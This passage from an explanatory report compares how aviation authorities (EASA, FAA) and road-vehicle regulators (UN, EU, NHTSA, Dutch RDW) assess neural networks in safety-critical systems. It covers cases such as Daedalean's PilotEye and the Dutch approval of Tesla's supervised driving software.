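NPA 2025-07 would turn part of this work into regulation. It proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists 17 regulations or groups of regulations to amend, on subjects from airworthiness to ground handling.

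The NPA responds to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For aviation, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. A manufacturer would then meet the requirements as part of its aviation approval. The Act treats road vehicles similarly, by amending the laws under which authorities approve new models.

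### The industry standard that is still a draft

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a guideline for learned systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. If EASA and the FAA accepted it, a manufacturer could follow one process for both agencies, as it can with DO-178C.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gives June 2026 as the target for publishing the guideline. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE planned a second for March 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the guideline as under development. The committee missed its target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the guideline as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents, including one with worked examples, are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without them.

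The first issue covers networks for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management. It applies only up to DAL C, so an applicant whose safety assessment leads to DAL A or B cannot use it. It also excludes online learning, and engineers must train the network on labelled examples before use and then freeze it. The committee describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which would make little sense if the weights could change during flight. A second issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

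NASA's NF-15B controller would therefore fail the first test, because its weights changed in flight, and it would probably exceed the DAL limit too. The ACAS Xu networks are frozen and learned from a table of scores, but a collision avoidance system could easily require a DAL above C. The limit excludes some of the networks that are easiest to verify, because the draft bases it on the consequences of failure and not on how much engineers can prove.

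### How the FAA's approach differs

EASA began with general guidance and is working towards individual approvals. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is moving from individual approvals towards general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to work within existing procedures wherever possible, start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and allow more uses as it gains experience. At first it will approve only frozen networks, which it calls "learned" AI to distinguish them from "learning" AI.

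The FAA settles new questions through Issue Papers, which record its agreement with an applicant on how to show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because it was at Design Assurance Level D and the pilot would always make the decision. The company submitted details of the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an Issue Paper that sets out the evidence required.

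Bezzecchi and colleagues say this demonstrates that existing processes can certify machine learning. An approved Issue Paper is evidence that Collins and the FAA agreed on a method, but it is not approval of a product. Cofer also works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own project.

| | EASA | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | General guidance and rules | Individual projects |
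| Way to settle a new question | Certification Review Item or special condition | Issue Paper |
| Emphasis | Data, training and the finished network | Measured properties of the finished network |
| First uses | Below DAL B | Low-risk uses, such as DAL D advice |
| Online learning | Excluded at first | Excluded at first |

EASA worries mainly that ED-324 will arrive too late to support the rules that the AI Act requires. The FAA thinks ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network itself. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, the effect of small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets each requirement.

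The FAA has a point, because a developer could keep perfect records and still produce a bad network. But if the training and test data both lack snow, the measured error will look low, and a review of how the developer collected the data is more likely to reveal the gap. The two kinds of evidence reveal different mistakes, and an applicant seeking approval from both authorities may need to produce both anyway.

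*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research carried out between 2021 and 2024, evaluates verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI and machine learning systems with confidence. The report does not change FAA policy.

### PilotEye

PilotEye shows how long the process can take. In 2020, Daedalean and Avidyne, a US maker of aircraft electronics, agreed to develop it. Daedalean supplies the neural networks and a programmable chip, and Avidyne supplies most of the hardware and is the official applicant. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft, and at the same time asked EASA to validate it.

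The companies are seeking approval at DAL C, which Daedalean considers appropriate for a Level 1 system (Avionics News, 2023). PilotEye only gives advice, so a pilot who gets no warning can still see the other aircraft out of the window. The networks are frozen, and Daedalean tests any update before mechanics install it on the ground.

By April 2022 the FAA had issued an Issue Paper and EASA a Certification Review Item, according to Daedalean's roadmap *Robust & Safe*. The roadmap predicted certification in 2023 and, in 2024, an upgrade of Daedalean's landing system to DAL B so that it could control an aircraft directly in an emergency. In May 2023, Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that he still expected PilotEye to be certified that year, but that its novelty created some risk of delay.

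In October 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that the system had passed two of four audits and that the third had begun that summer. These audits normally examine the plans, the development, the verification results and the complete package, in that order, so PilotEye had not yet passed the audit of its verification results. AOPA also reported that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

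The expected date then moved to 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early that year. The description fits PilotEye, but CAPA does not name the system.

On 5 January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but does not name a certificate, an authority or an aircraft. The word might refer to technology designed to meet certification standards, or to approval of something other than PilotEye. An approval would be a supplemental type certificate with a number and a list of the aircraft it covers.

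The accounts by AOPA, CAPA and Destinus mention no such certificate. EASA's paper of September 2026 does not name an approved product either, and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring. PilotEye's approval therefore remains unconfirmed. Destinus says Daedalean will continue its civil work, but has put Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, in charge of military programmes, so PilotEye may no longer be the company's priority.

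### Are the demands proportionate?

Developers argue that delay harms safety. Many gliders and light aircraft do not transmit their position, so a conventional traffic display cannot show them, but a camera may detect them. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that learned systems could help helicopter crews find casualties and avoid obstacles. They warn that if EASA and the FAA require different evidence, the duplicated work could make such systems too expensive to develop. They do not estimate the cost or the number of accidents the systems would prevent.

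EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit and says the evidence it requires should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may not need qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces. But EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, and it warns that people may trust a system too much.

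Some invented figures show why both sides could be right about PilotEye. Suppose pilots miss 40% of conflicting aircraft and the system misses 10%, independently of the pilots. Together they would miss 4%. If the pilots came to rely on the system and looked outside less, they might miss 70%, but the combined figure would still be only 7%. In haze, however, attentive pilots might miss 50% and the system 80%. If pilots relying on the system missed 70%, the combined figure would be 56%, more than the 50% that attentive pilots would miss without the system. AOPA reports that PilotEye's performance falls as visibility worsens. An authority therefore has good reason to ask how the system performs throughout its ODD, and how pilots will know when they have left it.

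PilotEye's delays are weak evidence that the demands are excessive. The companies have not published the audit findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much time they spent agreeing new methods with the authorities, following those methods, or solving ordinary engineering problems. The first applicant also has to do work that later ones may avoid. Gouverneur told AOPA that the framework Daedalean developed with EASA applies to any machine learning process. If so, the next developer should need less time.

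The strictest limit is the exclusion of DAL A and B, where the authorities and the industry have not agreed on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine learning at these levels, and will not relax the requirements just because the network is a small part of a larger system. Daedalean has argued that moving from DAL C to DAL A requires more verification but the same implementation steps. That may be true of the engineering, but the added verification is the hard part, because testing alone cannot realistically demonstrate the failure rates required at DAL A.

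## What do road-vehicle rules require of a neural network?

Road-vehicle law requires less evidence about a neural network than aviation authorities do. In Europe, an authority must approve a steering system before a manufacturer may sell cars with it, but the authority mainly examines how the car behaves and how the manufacturer manages safety. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government acts afterwards if a car proves unsafe. The most detailed requirements for a network's training data are in voluntary standards.

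### Approval before sale and self-certification

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car that keeps itself in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, and a controller steers the car between them.

To sell the car in Europe, the manufacturer applies for type approval, which covers every car built to the same design. It submits safety documents and a sample car to one country's authority. The authority, or a test organisation it appoints, audits the documents and tests the car. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation then have to accept the approval. Before making a software change that affects an approved function, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority.

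To sell the same car in the United States, the manufacturer certifies on a label that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not check this before the car goes on sale, but it tests some cars afterwards, investigates complaints and can order a recall. The standards contain no test of how well a car follows its lane, so the manufacturer has nothing specific to certify for this function. The manufacturer must still recall the car if a steering defect makes it unsafe.

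| | UN and EU type approval | US self-certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who produces the evidence | The manufacturer, with further tests by the authority | The manufacturer |
| When an outsider sees it | Before sale, and before relevant updates | When NHTSA asks for it, usually after a problem |
| Who checks it | The authority or its test organisation | NHTSA |
| What happens if the system is unsafe | The authority refuses or withdraws approval, or demands a correction | The manufacturer recalls the cars |

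Approval can stop a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, but the authority must decide from limited tests. Self-certification lets improvements reach drivers sooner, though the first sign of a problem may be a crash. Tesla, for example, began updating FSD's visibility monitor seven months after a fatal crash.

### Which standard covers a missed lane marking

Suppose the car drifts out of its lane because the system missed a marking. Three international standards may apply, depending on the cause.

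ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component or a programming mistake, and defines the ASIL grades. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the design was not good enough for the situation or someone misused the system in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI components and adds requirements for their data and training. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

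| Why the system missed the marking | Main standard | What engineers should have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A memory fault changed some of the network's weights | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and hand control back safely |
| A programmer swapped two image coordinates | ISO 26262 | Find the mistake through reviews and tests |
| Low sun on a wet road hid the marking from a working camera | ISO 21448 | Identify the condition, then improve the sensing or restrict use |
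| The training images contained no yellow markings from roadworks | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 | Specify what the data must cover, find the gap and retrain |

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver failing to notice the drift because the system had seemed reliable for months.

ISO 26262 alone is not enough for a neural network, because a network can make a dangerous mistake even when none of its weights has been corrupted. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For example, low sun on a wet road starts as an unknown hazard. Once a test reveals it, engineers can reduce the risk and test again. They must also keep looking for unknown hazards and argue that few enough remain.

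UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on certain motorways. Supporting claims would be that it detects lane markings there and that it stops safely when it can't detect them. The evidence might include test results, a review of the training data and reports from cars in service. UL 4600 lists subjects that the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark, such as a number of failure-free miles. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the assessor's competence.

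All four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but they can still affect an approval. Under UN Regulation 157, for instance, the people who audit a manufacturer's safety documents should be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448. A manufacturer that ignored both would have to persuade those auditors in some other way.

### The UN rules on steering

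Three UN regulations apply to cars that steer themselves some or all of the time:

| UN Regulation | What it covers | Who has to watch the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 79 | Steering equipment, including basic lane keeping | The driver, with hands on the wheel |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads | The system, until it hands back control |
| 171 | Assistance that combines steering with control of speed | The driver, in some cases with hands off the wheel |

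The lane-keeping car described above falls under Regulation 79. It must warn the driver within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, and its sideways acceleration may not exceed 3 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, that limits it to bends with a radius of at least 257 metres. The driver must also be able to override the steering with moderate force. These rules apply however the software works, and they limit the harm a bad command from the network can do.

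Regulation 157 took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. When the system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds, it brings the car to a stop.

Regulation 157 sets out which crashes the system should be able to avoid, using a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and at 60 km/h the car travels 19 metres in that time. If this driver would have avoided a crash, the system should avoid it too. An authority can apply this test without knowing anything about the network.

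Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires the system to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if not. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must report on the system's performance after it goes on sale.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for the first worldwide rules on cars that drive themselves without supervision. The rules do not cover driver assistance. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical requirements, one for each of two agreements. Countries in the first agreement, from 1958, accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, and voted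 to add the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no such arrangement.

The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. That seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote.

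GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists the vehicles covered, which include cars, buses, vans and trucks. WAM and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describe what a manufacturer must provide:

1. **A safety management system.** Auditors check how the company manages safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life. For a neural network, this could include who decides whether a retrained version is ready for the road.
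2. **A safety case.** The company has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.
3. **Tests.** The company has to use simulation, a test track and real roads. Its simulation tools must meet criteria for credibility.
4. **Monitoring in service.** The company must keep track of how its vehicles perform and report on it. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

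"No unreasonable risk" is much less precise than aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. How strict the regulation is will depend on how authorities interpret it. The guidance on evidence was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) listed it for discussion in September. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

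The requirements described so far apply to the whole driving system, whether or not it contains a network. The drafters did discuss AI, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper entitled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", but the title alone does not show that manufacturers have any specific duty concerning learned components. Regulations 79, 157 and 171 also concentrate on the vehicle and its safety documents. The EU's AI Act does not directly impose requirements on learned components in road vehicles, because it leaves those vehicles to the type-approval laws that it amends.

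The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these approvals cover only small production series.

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. The driver remains legally responsible but does not have to hold the wheel.

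Parts of the system did not fit Regulation 171, so Tesla also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows a country to approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements would make it. The approval is provisional. Other EU countries can choose to recognise it, and a committee of all the member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

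Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents covering more than 400 requirements. The test programme included about 4,500 scenarios on a track and 13,000 rides with customers. According to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a June debate in the Dutch parliament, the RDW also did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing, with over 1,000 test runs. Its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics and compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. The test vehicles had driven 1.8 million km in Europe.

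This is far more outside scrutiny than the system received before its release in the United States. But the comparison may favour the system if the test drivers were more attentive than ordinary owners. The distance is also short for finding rare problems. A dangerous situation that arises once every 10 million km would have only about a 16% chance of occurring in 1.8 million km.

The RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant" or say how much of that distance they drove with the system on. At the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the absence of a fatal crash is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

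When the RDW announced the approval, it said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In its June explanation, it said "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. The RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not directly comparable, so a US record, good or bad, does not automatically apply in Europe.

As a condition, Tesla must report on the system monthly instead of yearly. Objections from other countries have since led to more changes. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits. Drivers had been able to set a margin of up to 50% above the limit. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that Germany agreed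 to support approval if the margin was capped at 10%, on the grounds that going slightly over the limit can help traffic flow.

The RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November, and Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that it resets to zero each time the car starts. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the new margin cuts the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 75 km/h as at 50 km/h, and 1.21 times as much at 55 km/h. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Later in the year the RDW approved earlier warnings for inattentive drivers and a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

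These changes make the system more cautious and its name less misleading, but they do not show how accurately its networks recognise cyclists or red lights.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to both the evidence and the procedure. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC argues that no public evidence supports the claimed safety benefit, and points to the US investigations into red lights and poor visibility. The RDW says it cannot publish everything because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. That is a legitimate reason to withhold some design details, but it is harder to see why the RDW can't publish the crash rates in its comparison. ETSC also cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. The RDW's review of Tesla's statistics partly answers this concern, but outsiders cannot repeat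 the review.

ETSC objects to the procedure because the committee meets behind closed doors. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a vote in favour would also oblige the European Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. An exemption for one company could therefore lead to new rules for all companies.

The committee planned to vote on 15 December 2026. Authorisation needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 4 December, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would vote yes, after earlier objections. Nearly a dozen other countries had recognised the Dutch approval by then. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and so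 will the other countries' recognitions of it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, which cites the Danish road authority.

### The US position in late 2026

The US government does not approve driver-assistance software before its release, as TechCentral.ie points out. Federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and protection in a crash. The rule closest to a test of a neural network is NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. It sets speeds at which a car must avoid hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian, and lets the manufacturer decide how the car recognises them.

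Some federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. A manufacturer whose design cannot comply may apply for a temporary exemption. One ground is that the car is at least as safe overall, and an exemption on that ground covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lighting to vehicles without manual controls. These changes would make driverless cars easier to sell, but would not add a test of how well they drive.

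NHTSA proposed a more relevant programme, AV STEP, in January 2025. Companies that joined would give the agency more information about their automated vehicles and have independent assessors examine their safety processes. This would resemble part of the new UN regulation, except that joining would be voluntary. The US voted for the UN rules in June 2026, which commits the government to consider them through its own rulemaking process, but not to adopt them.

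States control who may operate vehicles on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company needs further permission to carry paying passengers. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A car using FSD needs none of these permits, because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. Cars with similar networks can therefore face very different scrutiny, depending on whether the company makes a person or the system responsible.

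### Should authorities test the car or examine the network?

The argument for testing only the car is that its behaviour is what hurts people. A rule about behaviour applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written program, so it does not go out of date when developers change their methods. The FAA's doubts about judging aircraft networks by how developers built them also apply to cars.

However, an authority can test only a small sample of situations. If no test includes yellow markings at roadworks, a network that always misses them will pass. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% per run. Manufacturers may also tune a network to tests they know about.

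An authority that examined the training data could find this problem sooner. If only 200 of 2 million images showed yellow markings, a reviewer could ask why before any car drove through roadworks. This is the main argument for examining the development process, and it is stronger when a company retrains its network often, because repeating every road test for each version would be slow and expensive.

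But nobody can list every condition that the data should cover, and even many suitable images would not prove that the network had learned the right thing from them. For example, road tests showed that the NVIDIA networks relied on simulator distortions, a problem that counting sunny and rainy images would not have revealed.

The two methods work best together, with the review of the data helping to choose the tests. After finding the shortage of yellow markings, an authority could send the car through roadworks at night and in rain without telling the manufacturer in advance. The new UN regulation partly combines the two methods by adding audits of safety management to vehicle tests. But an auditor could be satisfied that the manufacturer has a procedure for checking its training data without looking at the data closely enough to notice the shortage.
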